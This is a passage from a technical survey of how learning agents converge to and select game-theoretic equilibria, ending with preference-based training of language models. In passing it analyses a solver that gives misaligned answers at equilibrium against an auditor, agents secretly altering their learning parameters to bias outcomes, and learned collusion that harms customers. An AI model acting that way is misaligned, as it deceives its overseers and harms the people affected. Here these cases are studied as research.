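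for every other set of policies π close to it. The left-hand side multiplies each gradient by the corresponding distance from equilibrium and adds up the results, so a negative value means that the gradients on balance point back towards π*. At a second-order stationary equilibrium, a condition on how the gradients change ensures that this quantity is at most −μ‖π − π*‖² nearby, for some positive μ.

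Players who start close enough to a stable equilibrium converge to it with a probability as close to 1 as desired if their steps are small enough and shrink at a suitable rate. If the equilibrium is also second-order stationary and the players estimate gradients from their own rewards, their expected squared distance from it shrinks in proportion to 1/√n after n episodes, as long as they stay nearby. These results apply to the policies the players actually use, not to an average of those policies.

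Players can reach a strict equilibrium exactly in a finite number of episodes if they add up their gradient steps before projecting onto the set of policies. A strict equilibrium lies at a corner of that set, and the running total eventually moves so far beyond the corner that a few noisy estimates can't move the projected policy away from it.

Giannou and colleagues explain that such guarantees have to be local because a game may have several equilibria or a cycle that attracts the players, and because a run of unlucky gradient estimates can push players out of the region from which they would have converged. The region that a proof covers can also be tiny. For exact gradients, *Gradient play in stochastic games* gives a formula for its size around a strict equilibrium. In the stag hunt, the formula covers only hunters who each start with a stag probability of at least about 99.8%, although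 starting probabilities above 75% for both are enough for convergence.

These results offer little help with mixed equilibria. In a one-shot game, if one player alone shifts probability among its best responses, its own gradient stays the same and doesn't move it back to the equilibrium, so a mixed equilibrium is never stable in the sense above. The theorems therefore don't cover matching pennies or the mixed equilibrium between solver and auditor. Giannou and colleagues acknowledge that even in stochastic games it is hard to construct a second-order stationary equilibrium that isn't strict.

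*Actor-Critic Algorithms for Learning Nash Equilibria in N-player General-Sum Games* (Prasad, Prashanth and Bhatnagar, 2014) presents a method for players who can see one another's actions and rewards. The method learns values and policies at different speeds. Its stable limit points are the stationary Nash equilibria of any finite discounted game where every state can be reached from every other under all policies. Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem on uncoupled learning does not apply, because the players use one another's rewards. In a test game with 810,000 states, the method needed only about 21 iterations per state. Finding equilibria is still PPAD-hard, so the method is probably slow or fails in some games.

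Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics and Convergences for Markov Coevolutionary Opinion Formation Games*, prove a weaker result for optimistic gradient ascent, a relative of the extragradient method, in general-sum stochastic games. Either the players reach an approximate Nash equilibrium or the price of anarchy is bounded, but the theorem doesn't determine in advance which outcome a designer will get.

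### Linear-quadratic games

Many control problems have continuous states and actions. In a linear-quadratic game, the next state is a linear function of the current state and the players' actions, and each player's cost is quadratic. For example, two heaters might share a room. Each sets its output in proportion to the gap between the temperature and a target, so its policy is a single number, the ratio of output to gap. Its cost increases with the squared gap and with its own squared output.

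In linear quadratic problems with one player, policy gradient provably finds the best policy. For the two-player zero-sum version, *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient for Sequential Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2019) proves that policy gradient converges to the Nash equilibrium when the players update in turn, as leader and follower.

*Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games* (Mazumdar, Ratliff and colleagues, 2019) shows that simultaneous gradient steps can fail to converge to a Nash equilibrium when the players' costs are not opposed. If the starting states vary in every direction, every point where all the gradients are zero is a Nash equilibrium. But the equilibrium can be a saddle point of the learning process, where small deviations shrink in some directions and grow in others. Players who start at random near such an equilibrium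 have probability zero of converging to it, even with arbitrarily small steps.

The mixed equilibrium of the stag hunt is also a saddle point, which hunters reach only if p + q starts at exactly 1.5. Otherwise they converge to another equilibrium, but players in a linear-quadratic game with only one equilibrium have no other to converge to. In simulations, Mazumdar and colleagues saw players settle into cycles, and even the average of the policies in a cycle was not an equilibrium. They generated many games that meet their conditions for policy gradient to fail, which suggests that such games are common.

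A stability condition makes convergence possible, at least for a different learning method. Chu, Gao and Zhang (2026), in *Learning under Opponent Unawareness in Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Games*, study players who may not know they have opponents. Each player estimates how the state responds to its own actions, computes the best policy for that estimate, and follows it for a while with some random variation. Without knowing it, the player is approximately best responding to the others' latest policies.

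Chu and colleagues prove that the players converge to the equilibrium with probability 1 if best responding brings them closer to it, the state remains stable under every permitted set of policies, and some technical conditions hold. The first condition requires that when the players' policies are at a distance d from the equilibrium, their best responses are at a distance of at most ζd from it, for some ζ below 1.

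The speed of convergence depends heavily on ζ. Suppose the players double the length of each learning period and use the standard exploration schedule. If ζ is below about 0.84, the error shrinks roughly as t^(−1/4), so reducing it to a tenth takes 10,000 times as long. With ζ = 0.95, the theorem guarantees the same reduction only after about 30 trillion times as long. In simulations that violated the condition, the players' policies could keep oscillating.

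### Independent chains and variational stability

General-sum games also become easier to learn if no player can affect another player's state. For example, delivery robots might each manage their own battery while competing for the same customers. *Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains* (Etesami, 2026) analyses games in which each player's next state depends only on its own current state and action, while its reward may depend on every player's state and action.

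A stationary policy determines the long-run frequency with which a player takes each action in each of its states. When the other players' frequencies are fixed, a player's average reward is linear in its own frequencies. The stochastic game therefore becomes a one-shot game in which each player chooses its frequencies. The transition probabilities determine which frequencies are possible, and the players have to learn these probabilities while playing.

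Each player in Etesami's algorithm sees only its own state, action and reward, and takes one gradient-based step after every observation. For any reward functions, average regret after T steps falls roughly as 1/√T, so the empirical distribution of play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. The amount of experience needed depends on the number of states each player has rather than the number of joint states.

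Etesami adds a condition, global variational stability, under which the current policies converge to an ε-Nash equilibrium. The condition usually requires ⟨v(π), π − π*⟩ to be negative everywhere except at the equilibrium π*, whereas Giannou and colleagues require this only near the equilibrium. In the game with payoff xy, this quantity is xy − xy = 0 everywhere, so the gradients point neither towards the equilibrium nor away from it, and steps of any fixed size move the players farther from it.

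Variational stability also rules out a second equilibrium. At any equilibrium, moving in any direction, including towards π*, gives no first-order gain, so the quantity can't be negative there. The condition requires it to be negative everywhere except at π*, so no other point can be an equilibrium. The stag hunt has more than one equilibrium and therefore fails the condition. A designer who can show that a game meets the condition has no selection problem, but still has to check that the only equilibrium is desirable.

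### What the proofs assume

The table compares the assumptions of these policy-gradient proofs with the usual training of large neural networks.

| Assumption | What the proofs require | Do large networks meet it in practice? |
|---|---|---|
| Game structure | A shared potential, a two-player zero-sum game, or an equilibrium that attracts nearby players | Only by design, for example if the designer gives all players the same reward |
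| Exploration and coverage | Every state has a positive chance of a visit, and players keep trying every action | No. Training reaches only a tiny part of a large state space |
| Gradient noise | Estimates that are correct on average, or whose bias fades, with limits on the noise | Partly. Large batches reduce noise, but learned value estimates add bias |
| Step sizes | Very small constant steps, or steps that shrink at a set rate | Rarely. Designers choose step sizes by trial and error |
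| Policy class | A separate probability for every action in every state, or a linear policy in linear-quadratic games | No. All states share the network's parameters |
| Starting point | Any point in potential games, or a point near the equilibrium for local results | Yes for potential games. Otherwise unknown, because nobody knows where the equilibria are |

Language models are far from satisfying the coverage and policy-class assumptions. A model's state is the text so far, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens. No training run can visit them all, and no model can store separate probabilities for each.

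Sharing parameters also breaks gradient domination. In the earlier version of the two-coin game, where the player uses a single probability for every state, this sharing traps the player at two tails, and better coverage wouldn't help. Giannou and colleagues leave neural-network policies to future work. Training may still succeed when these assumptions fail, but the theorems no longer give a reason to expect it.

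### Exploitability

Without a proof, one can still test the policies that training produces. Exploitability measures how much players could gain by best responding to the current policies, and it is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium. For two-player zero-sum games, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, define it as

[ max U(π₁′, π₂) − min U(π₁, π₂′) ] / 2,

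where U is player 1's payoff, the maximum is over player 1's policies and the minimum is over player 2's. This is what a perfect opponent would win on average by playing each side half the time. If both players in rock-paper-scissors choose rock 40% of the time and the other two actions 30% each, a perfect opponent always plays paper and wins 0.1 per round on average, so exploitability is 0.1.

In general-sum games, one can instead report the most that any single player could gain by changing only its own policy. Either measure works however the policies were trained, but neither measures whether the equilibrium is desirable. In a stag hunt, for example, two hunters who always hunt hare have an exploitability of zero, even though both would be better off if they hunted stag together.

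Computing exploitability exactly requires finding a best response among all possible policies, which is infeasible in most large games. Researchers can instead freeze the policies and train an opponent against them. A best response would gain at least as much as this opponent, so the opponent's gain is a lower bound on exploitability. A large gain proves that the policies are far from equilibrium, but a gain of zero may mean either that they are at an equilibrium or that the opponent was badly trained.

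Estimates of how close agents are to equilibrium can depend heavily on the quality of the best response. In the earlier pricing experiments, the sellers seemed close to equilibrium until Lopes de Moraes and De Losso computed exact best responses in their reproduction.

Matches between trained policies are an even weaker test, because a policy can beat many opponents and still be easy to exploit. For example, rock beats scissors and scissors beats paper, but rock loses to paper.

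Rudolph and colleagues wrote programs that compute exact exploitability for five games in about 30 to 90 seconds per pair of policies. The games are a version of liar's dice and four versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex in which players can't see each other's moves. Each game has 6 million to 27 million information states, the situations a player can tell apart.

They used these programs to test a common belief that ordinary policy-gradient methods fail in games with hidden information. They compared three such methods, including the widely used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), with four more specialised ones:

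- neural fictitious self-play (NFSP), based on fictitious play
- PSRO, which repeatedly adds a best response to a growing set of policies
- ESCHER, based on minimising regret separately in each information state
- R-NaD, a policy-gradient method that researchers developed for the board game Stratego

For each game and method, Rudolph and colleagues tried 50 settings, with three runs of 10 million training steps each. They then reran the five best settings with ten new random seeds. The study took 7,000 runs and more than 345,000 hours of processor time.

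None of the specialised methods outperformed the three ordinary ones, which did about equally well. NFSP and R-NaD matched or came close to them in a few cases. ESCHER was uncompetitive in every game, and PSRO in most. Matches between the trained policies showed a similar pattern.

All three ordinary methods limit how far each update moves the policy and reward some randomness. Rudolph and colleagues used a larger reward for randomness than is usual in single-agent training. The game with payoff xy shows how this kind of regularisation can help. Suppose we subtract 0.05x² from player 1's payoff and 0.05y² from player 2's, which pulls x and y towards zero. With a step size of 0.1, 100 steps then shrink the distance from equilibrium to about 0.61 of its initial value, whereas without the penalties the distance grows.

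The penalties don't move the equilibrium in this game, but in general they do. *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2024) proves a matching guarantee for a policy-gradient method in two-player zero-sum games with hidden information. At some point during training, the players get close to an equilibrium of the regularised game, which is only approximately an equilibrium of the original one.

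Rudolph and colleagues regard their hypothesis about policy gradients as unproven. Four of the five games are similar, and the study used the original versions of NFSP and PSRO rather than their many later variants. The specialised methods might also do better with settings outside the range tested or with more training. In preliminary experiments, the exploitability of all the methods was still falling after 10 million steps.

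## Reaching one chosen equilibrium

A proof that learning converges does not establish which equilibrium the players reach. In the one-day stag hunt, hunters who start out equally likely to choose stag or hare end up both hunting hare, the worse equilibrium. With small gradient steps, only one in eight of the possible pairs of starting probabilities leads to both hunting stag.

Hare is the risk-dominant equilibrium. In a symmetric game with two actions, this means that hare is the better choice against a partner who is equally likely to choose either action. It also means that a hunter loses more by deviating alone from the hare equilibrium (3) than from the stag equilibrium (1). Stag would be risk-dominant only if sharing it were worth more than 6 to each hunter.

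More training doesn't remove this bias. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* describes a game in which independent learners who never stop exploring settle on an equilibrium worth 3 instead of one worth 4, because the first is more robust to a partner's mistakes. More data, a larger network or a better learning rate would not close the gap, but a deliberate bias in how agents learn, such as optimistic initial value estimates, can.

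Asking which equilibria are learnable does not help either. *A Note on Learnable Nash Equilibrium* (2026) considers smooth learning rules that never move a player towards a lower payoff against the current strategies. In almost every symmetric two-player game, each pure equilibrium is learnable by some rule of this kind, so both the stag and the hare equilibria are learnable.

### Finding the best equilibrium

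A designer who wants the best equilibrium may be unable to find it. Gilboa and Zemel proved in 1989 that it is NP-hard to decide whether a two-player game has an equilibrium with payoffs above a given level. Conitzer and Sandholm later showed that it is NP-hard even to approximate the highest total equilibrium payoff to within any fixed factor.

Mixed equilibria make it hard to find the equilibria of one-shot games. Pure equilibria are easy to list in a two-player game by checking each cell of the payoff table for a profitable deviation. In a stochastic game the same check becomes impractical, because the number of deterministic policies grows exponentially with the number of states. A designer who builds the game around a known target, such as honest answers, avoids the search but still has to get the players to reach that target.

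### Selection by rare mistakes

In 1993 Young, and separately Kandori, Mailath and Rob, studied what happens when learning players occasionally make mistakes. If mistakes can move play from any outcome to any other, the long-run frequency of each outcome does not depend on where the players started. An outcome is stochastically stable if its long-run frequency approaches a positive value as the mistake rate ε goes to zero.

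Log-linear learning is a simple example. In each round, one randomly chosen player reconsiders and picks each action with probability proportional to 1/ε raised to the power of that action's payoff. In the stag hunt with ε = 0.1, a hunter whose partner hunts stag switches to hare with probability 1/11, since the weights are 10⁴ for stag and 10³ for hare. A hunter whose partner hunts hare switches to stag with probability about 1/1,000. In the long run, the pair spends 98.8% of its time hunting hare together and 1% hunting stag together. As ε shrinks, the share of time spent hunting hare together approaches 100%.

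*Equilibrium Selection for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zardini and colleagues, 2024) reviews the general method, which assigns a move resistance R if its probability shrinks like εᴿ. Moving from stag to hare has resistance 1, and moving back has resistance 3. With more outcomes, one finds the set of paths to each outcome from all the others that has the lowest total resistance. The outcomes with the smallest of these totals are stochastically stable.

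In games with a potential, such as the stag hunt, log-linear learning selects the outcome with the highest potential, even if another has higher welfare. The potential leaves out how a player's change of action affects the others. When a hunter abandons a partner who is hunting stag, the potential falls by 1, the hunter's own loss, but the total payoff falls by 5.

### Rules that favour a high total

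Other learning rules make efficient outcomes stochastically stable. One, by Marden, Young and Pao, gives each player a mood, content or discontent, and requires it to see only its own actions and payoffs. Shah and Marden (2026), in *On the Fragility of Efficiency*, set out how it works when payoffs lie between 0 and 1:

- A content player repeats its action, except that with probability εᶜ it tries another. The constant c is at least the number of players.
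- A discontent player picks an action at random.
- A content player stays content if its action and payoff are unchanged. In every other case, the player becomes content with probability ε^(1 − u), where u is its latest payoff, and discontent otherwise.

If n discontent players try an outcome with total payoff W, they all become content with probability ε^(n − W), so they are more likely to settle on an outcome with a higher total. One experiment can upset any outcome, so no outcome is favored for being harder to leave.

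Suppose two hunters who both chase hares interfere with each other and get 2 each, while a lone hare hunter gets 3. Dividing payoffs by 5 puts them in the required range. With ε = 0.01, two discontent hunters who try stag together both become content with probability 0.16, compared with 0.004 if they both try hare. But with c = 2, a content hunter experiments only about once in 10,000 rounds, so the hunters can take a long time to correct a bad start.

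The theorem requires the game to be interdependent, meaning that any group of players can always affect the payoff of somebody outside it. The original stag hunt fails this condition because a hare hunter gets 3 whatever the partner does. In that game, one experiment can break up a pair hunting stag, but it takes two to break up a pair hunting hare, so the rule favours hare.

This rule maximises the total payoff even when the result is not an equilibrium, so it selects mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. A related rule by Pradelski and Young selects the pure equilibrium with the highest total payoff, if the game is interdependent and has a pure equilibrium.

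### Selection in stochastic games

Zhang and colleagues extend these results to stochastic games with a fixed number of steps. Their algorithm runs a one-shot rule separately in every state at every step, using estimated long-run values as the payoffs. The proof works backwards from the last step. Once average play settles at one step, it fixes the payoffs one step earlier.

Zhang and colleagues tested two learning rules on a two-stage stag hunt in which hunters get 3.75 each if they cooperate throughout and 1 each if they chase hares together. Over 100 runs of 10,000 updates, play concentrated on hare under log-linear learning and on stag under Marden, Young and Pao's rule.

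The players must see one another's actions and store a value for every joint action. Any condition the one-shot rule needs, such as interdependence, must hold in every state at every step. The theorem applies only in the limit as mistakes vanish, and it gives no rate of convergence.

*How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (Wang and Wu, 2026) covers discounted games without a last step. Each player holds a belief about the others' policies, plays a slightly randomised best response to it for a while, and then tests the belief against what it has seen. A player whose belief fails the test draws a new one, and a player whose belief passes still does so with probability ξⱽ, where ξ is a small number and V is the value the player expects.

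A single player's change of belief can disrupt everyone's play, so stability depends most on the player with the lowest value. With ξ = 0.1 in the one-day stag hunt, each hunter abandons a correct belief about once in 10,000 tests when both hunt stag, but once in 1,000 when both hunt hare. As ξ goes to zero, play concentrates on approximate equilibria that give the worst-off player as much as possible. A designer can also favour one player by making it abandon its beliefs more often than the others do at the same value.

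The same rule can produce an outcome that people outside the game, such as customers, would reject. Wang and Wu apply the rule to firms that repeatedly choose how much to produce. If the firms are patient enough, remember enough and observe one another accurately enough, suitable learning settings make every selected outcome collusive, and even the least profitable firm earns more than the competitive benchmark. For identical firms, profits can come arbitrarily close to the monopoly level. Unlike most of the pricing algorithms in earlier experiments, these firms end up near an equilibrium.

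### Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning

A method from February 2026 lets the designer state the objective directly. In Kiremitci, Donmez and Sayin (2026), in *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning in Stochastic Games via Single-bit Feedback*, the agents see the state and their own actions and rewards, and broadcast one bit each after every phase of exploration. A phase works as follows:

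1. Each agent picks a deterministic stationary policy at random and follows it for a fixed number of steps, with occasional random actions.
2. From its own experience, it estimates the value Uᵢ of what it did and the value of its best response.
3. If the first is within a tolerance εᵢ of the second, the agent signals "content" with probability ξ^(Cᵢ − Uᵢ), where Cᵢ is at least its highest possible value. Otherwise it signals "discontent".
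4. If everybody signals "content", each agent adds one to the count for the policy it has just used.

After enough phases, each agent commits to the policy with the highest count. The method works because independent probabilities multiply, which adds up their exponents. If the policies π form an approximate equilibrium with total value W(π), everybody signals "content" with probability ξ^(C − W(π)), where C is the sum of the Cᵢ. If π is not an approximate equilibrium, this never happens. Among the phases that everybody endorses, each π therefore appears with a probability proportional to

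exp(β W(π)), where β = −ln ξ.

No agent has to reveal its payoffs. In the one-day stag hunt with ξ = 0.1 and Cᵢ = 4, the hunters always endorse stag when both try it. When both try hare, each signals "content" with probability 0.1, so they endorse it once in 100 tries on average. They never endorse an outcome where one tries stag and the other hare. The designer can also weight the agents differently, or favour more equal outcomes by maximising the product of their values instead of the sum.

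Kiremitci and colleagues measure regret as the total welfare lost compared with always playing the best approximate equilibrium. After T steps, its expected value is at most

C₁ + C₂ log T + C₃ηT,

where η is the rate of random actions during exploration. The last term grows in proportion to time. It arises because the agents judge policies while the others are acting partly at random, so they may commit to an equilibrium that is best only under those conditions. The theorem also assumes that the best equilibrium is unique and that each phase is long enough for accurate estimates.

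The main drawback is how long the search takes. With two players, two actions and ten states, each player has 2¹⁰ policies, so there are 2²⁰, or about a million, joint policies. A given equilibrium comes up about once in a million phases, and the agents may still fail to endorse it. The constant C₂ grows at least as fast as the square of the number of joint policies, and that square is about 10¹² here, so the logarithm helps little at realistic time scales.

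Kiremitci and colleagues tested games with three agents, three states and three actions per agent, which gives 19,683 joint policies. Average welfare over 50 runs came close to the target, but the main version used a million exploration phases of at least 200 steps each. For larger games, they suggest searching a smaller class of policies, though that class may exclude the best equilibrium.

The tolerances are also hard to set. In matching pennies, no deterministic pair of policies qualifies at a tolerance below 2, so at such a tolerance the agents would never endorse anything. If the tolerance is very large, the method maximises welfare without regard to equilibrium, and agents may gain a lot by deviating from the result.

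A follow-up, *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning Over Dynamic Networks* (2026), studies agents that communicate over a changing network. Its test game has seven agents and three pure equilibria. The outcome with the highest welfare is not one of them, so a designer has to choose between that outcome and the best equilibrium.

### Players who depart from the rule

These guarantees assume that every agent follows the algorithm and signals truthfully, but an agent can gain by doing otherwise. The two friends get 2 and 1 at the first café and 1 and 2 at the second, so both equilibria have a total of 3. If the first friend secretly uses ξ = 0.01 while the second uses 0.1, the first friend's payoff counts double. The first café then scores 5 and the second 4, so the friends end up at the café the first friend prefers. Kiremitci and colleagues note that an agent can increase its influence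 in this way.

Shah and Marden found the same weakness in the rule based on moods. Consider a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 0.5, mutual defection gives each 0.2, and a lone defector gets 0.8 while the cooperator gets 0. Suppose a player with payoff u becomes content with probability ε^(b(1 − u)), where all players are supposed to use the same b. If one player doubles its own b, the rule maximises a sum in which that player's payoff counts twice. This sum is 1.6 when that player defects alone and 1.5 when both cooperate, so the rule selects the lone defection, which gives the player 0.8 and its partner 0.

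A faulty player can do as much damage as a selfish one. If one player always cooperates, the other learns to defect, because the rule then maximises only the learner's own payoff. If one player acts at random, the others' strategies never converge.

Shah and Marden prove more generally that no rule using only a player's own actions and payoffs maximises welfare in every interdependent game when one player is stuck on an action or acts at random. If such a rule maximises welfare when all players follow it, there is also a game in which some player gains by switching to a different rule. Shah and Marden suggest that robustness may require communication, but the café example shows that a one-bit signal isn't enough. A company that trains all the agents itself can enforce a common rule, but agents with different owners may have reason to break it.

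### Steering with payments

A designer who already knows the target equilibrium can pay players to move towards it. Brian Hu Zhang, Farina and colleagues study this in *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (2023), where a mediator watches players who use no-regret methods and adds non-negative payments to their rewards.

In the stag hunt, the mediator can promise 3.5 to any hunter who hunts stag alone. A hunter who chooses stag then gets 4 if the other does too and 3.5 otherwise. Both are more than hare gives, so each choice of hare adds at least 0.5 to a hunter's regret. If each hunter's regret stays below 100 over 10,000 rounds, each chooses hare at most 200 times. The mediator pays only when the hunters choose differently, so it pays at most 1,400 in total, or 0.14 a round. If regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds, the mediator pays at most 0.014 a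 round over a million rounds.

The average payment can thus go to zero, but the total must be allowed to grow without a fixed limit. If the mediator's total spending were capped, hunters who ignored the payments and always hunted hare would lose at most the capped amount. Their average regret would still go to zero, so a no-regret guarantee alone would not force them to respond to the payments.

Permanent changes to the rewards can create an equilibrium that the original game lacks, whereas steering is meant to guide players to one that already exists. The payments therefore matter mostly until the players reach it. Once both hunters reliably choose stag, the mediator could withdraw the offer and neither hunter would gain by switching.

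The payment limit needed for steering also depends on what the mediator can observe. Zhang, Farina and colleagues show that a constant limit per round is enough if the mediator sees the players' full strategies. If it sees only their moves, a constant limit can be too low in games with several steps, but steering is still possible if the limit can depend on the game. In training, the designer can usually inspect the policies and can change rewards without spending money, so identifying a good target is likely to be harder than steering towards it.

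### Shaping other learners

An agent can also steer the others by accounting for how they learn. In learning with opponent-learning awareness (LOLA), which Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018, each agent predicts the other's next gradient step and adjusts its own policy to influence that step.

In the stag hunt, hunter 2's next step changes q by η(4p − 3), where η is the step size. Hunter 1 therefore climbs U₁(p, q + η(4p − 3)) instead of U₁(p, q), and its gradient becomes

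4q − 3 + η(32p − 12).

If both hunt stag with probability 0.7, the ordinary gradient is −0.2, which leads them towards hare. With η = 0.05, the new gradient is +0.32, because hunting stag more often now makes the partner more likely to do so later. If both hunters learn this way and start with the same probability of hunting stag, the starting probability they need to end up at stag falls from 0.75 to about 0.64. Hunters who start at 0.5 still end up at hare unless η is above 0.25.

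In *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026) tested a multi-step method related to LOLA. In their stag hunt, ordinary policy gradient led to cooperation from 27.0% of a grid of 441 starting points, and the multi-step method did so from 42.6%. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperation rose from 8% of runs to 37%. Nearly all the benefit came from the term that accounts for the other agent's learning. A term for the agent's own future learning made no difference when used alone.

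The correction generally isn't zero at an equilibrium, so leaving it on can move the point where learning settles. Shcherbinin and colleagues therefore propose phasing it out once the players are close to the target. They prove that ordinary policy gradient then converges to the target, if the players are already in the target's basin of attraction.

The evidence for neural networks is weak. In a cooperative cooking game, agents that corrected for each other's learning had a mean score of 4.77, against 3.10 for ordinary training. But the median was zero for every method, and one of the 25 runs with the correction scored 117, which accounts for nearly all of the 4.77. When the researchers phased out the full correction at a fixed time, none of the 25 runs succeeded.

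Shaping requires a model of how the other agents learn, including what they are rewarded for, so Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem on uncoupled learning does not apply to it. The shaper also uses it to increase its own reward. In the stag hunt, what helps one hunter helps the other, but at even odds in the café game, each friend's correction pushes towards the café that friend prefers.

### When stability implies a good outcome

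For some equilibria, stability under learning is evidence of quality. In *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational*, So and Ma (2025) study mixed equilibria that satisfy uniform stability, a condition under which players who start near the equilibrium stay near it for a broad class of learning rules. They prove that if this condition holds throughout a neighbourhood of a mixed equilibrium, the equilibrium is strategically Pareto optimal within that neighbourhood.

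To test for this, compare what a player earns after a joint change with what it would have earned by keeping its equilibrium strategy while the others changed. The equilibrium is strategically Pareto optimal if no joint change gives every player a positive difference. At the mixed equilibrium of the stag hunt, the difference is

4(p − 3/4)(q − 3/4)

for both hunters. If both hunt stag more often, both differences are positive, so the equilibrium fails the test and can't be uniformly stable. In matching pennies the two players' differences are always opposite, so the equilibrium passes.

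So and Ma also prove that when players gradually adjust towards slightly randomised best responses, small enough steps bring them close to a locally uniformly stable equilibrium, with an error that shrinks like 1/√T after T rounds. If the stability condition fails at the equilibrium itself, some rules of this type can't bring players arbitrarily close to it, whatever the step size.

The word "strategically" matters because the test leaves out effects that don't change any player's incentives. Suppose each player in matching pennies also receives 10 whenever the other shows heads. Neither player can affect its own bonus, so the equilibrium and the learning stay the same, and each player earns 5 on average. If both always showed heads, they would earn 11 and 9.

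The theorem covers one-shot games but not stochastic ones. It also does not cover strict equilibria, which learning can reach even when they are bad for everyone, as with mutual defection. An equilibrium can also pass the theorem's test and still be bad for the designer. The mixed equilibrium between the solver and the auditor passes because their differences always have opposite signs, yet 40% of the solver's answers there are misaligned.

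### Choosing within a zero-sum game

Selection can matter even in a two-player zero-sum game, where all equilibria give the players the same payoffs. In three-card Kuhn poker, the first player can bluff with the lowest card with any probability from 0 to 1/3 and still play an equilibrium strategy, provided it adjusts the rest of its strategy to match. Leal (2026) found in *Which Nash Equilibrium?* that the algorithm determines this probability. R-NaD, the method developed for Stratego, reached 18%, while CFR⁺, which minimises regret at each decision and averages play over time, reached about 7%.

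R-NaD penalises distance from a reference policy, which it periodically replaces with the current one. Starting from a uniform reference, it tends to find the equilibrium with the most randomness. Leal tested this on 180 random games whose equilibria are known exactly. In the 162 games where both R-NaD and CFR⁺ converged, R-NaD always reached the most random equilibrium, while CFR⁺ usually reached a less random one. The difference affected results against imperfect opponents by less than 0.02.

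The designer can also use the reference policy to steer training toward a chosen equilibrium. Leal (2026), in *Steering Equilibrium Selection in Regularized Self-Play via the Reference Policy*, started the reference at a requested equilibrium in five small games. Training ended within 0.007 of the requested probability on average, with almost no exploitability. The starting reference, not the starting policy, determined the result. Methods for training language models often include a similar penalty, usually to keep the model close to its original behaviour.

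Leal could steer the players precisely to a desired equilibrium only by using that equilibrium as the reference. With a fixed reference that was not an equilibrium, the players stayed exploitable by 0.08 to 0.25. Steering also failed near the edge of one game's set of equilibria, where the requested probability was 0.32 but the players reached 0.186. That result was still an equilibrium, with almost zero exploitability.

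## Training language models on human preferences as a game

In the games discussed so far, the players' rewards could be unrelated to what the designer wanted. Some methods for training language models tie the two more closely by using people's judgements of the models' answers as payoffs.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual approach, starts with people comparing pairs of answers. Developers then fit a reward model, which gives each answer y a score r(y). Under the standard Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person prefers y to y′ is

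exp r(y) / [exp r(y) + exp r(y′)].

Training pushes the language model towards answers with high scores. But scores rank all the answers in a single order, so they can't represent a cycle in which most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) treats training on human preferences as a game between two policies. For each prompt, a preference model estimates P(y ≻ y′), the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers answer y to answer y′. Both policies answer the prompt, and each policy's payoff is the estimated probability that the person prefers its answer. The payoffs add up to 1, so subtracting 1/2 from each makes the game zero-sum. Because the game is symmetric, it has an equilibrium in which both players use the same policy and each earns 1/2 before the subtraction.

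Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C. People prefer A to B with probability 0.6, B to C with probability 0.7 and C to A with probability 0.8. The table gives player 1's payoff.

| | Player 2: A | Player 2: B | Player 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1: A | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Player 1: B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Player 1: C | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Each answer loses to another, so the equilibrium policy has to randomise. Let it choose A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c. Every answer must have an expected payoff of 1/2 against this mixture, which requires 0.1b = 0.3c for A and 0.2c = 0.1a for B. Therefore a = 1/3, b = 1/2 and c = 1/6.

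A reward model fitted to equal numbers of all three comparisons would give B and C the same score, because each wins 55% of the time on average. If P(C ≻ A) rose to 0.81, C would have the highest score, and a language model fully optimised for this reward would always answer C, although people prefer B to C 70% of the time. The equilibrium probabilities would each change by less than one percentage point, and C would become slightly less likely even though people would prefer it to A more often.

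### What the equilibrium guarantees

No policy can win more than half of its comparisons with an equilibrium policy. This guarantee is an average over the answers the equilibrium policy might give, so for any particular answer there may be another that most people prefer. In the cycle there always is, and people prefer it 68% of the time on average.

The guarantee also covers only what the judges prefer. Suppose a question has one right answer and one wrong one, and each judge prefers the right one with probability 0.6. The equilibrium policy always gives the right answer, so it is more reliable than any single judge. But if a confident wrong answer persuades 60% of judges, the policy always gives the wrong one. A more accurate preference model would not help, because it would still predict that most judges prefer the wrong answer.

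The payoffs also don't measure how strongly people prefer one answer to another, so an answer that 51% of people slightly prefer beats one that the other 49% badly need.

### Majorities and cycles

A Condorcet winner is an answer that beats every other answer by a majority. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that if there are no ties, the equilibrium policy always gives the Condorcet winner when one exists and randomises when none does. They also prove that a reward model can match every majority preference if and only if those preferences contain no cycles.

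In a simulation with three answers, about 6% of the possible mixtures of rankings produced a cycle. Liu and colleagues show that cycles become almost certain as the number of answers grows, in a model where a fixed number of labellers, at least three, rank the answers partly at random. The chance of a Condorcet winner goes to zero, shrinking roughly as 1/√n with three labellers and n answers.

Much of this comes from having few labellers. In the model, the probability that one labeller ranks y above y′ follows the Bradley–Terry formula. If many more people ranked the same answers, and the answers differed in quality, majority preferences would therefore settle into a single order without cycles. The theorem also assumes a limit on how much better one answer can be than another, which excludes questions with one clearly right answer.

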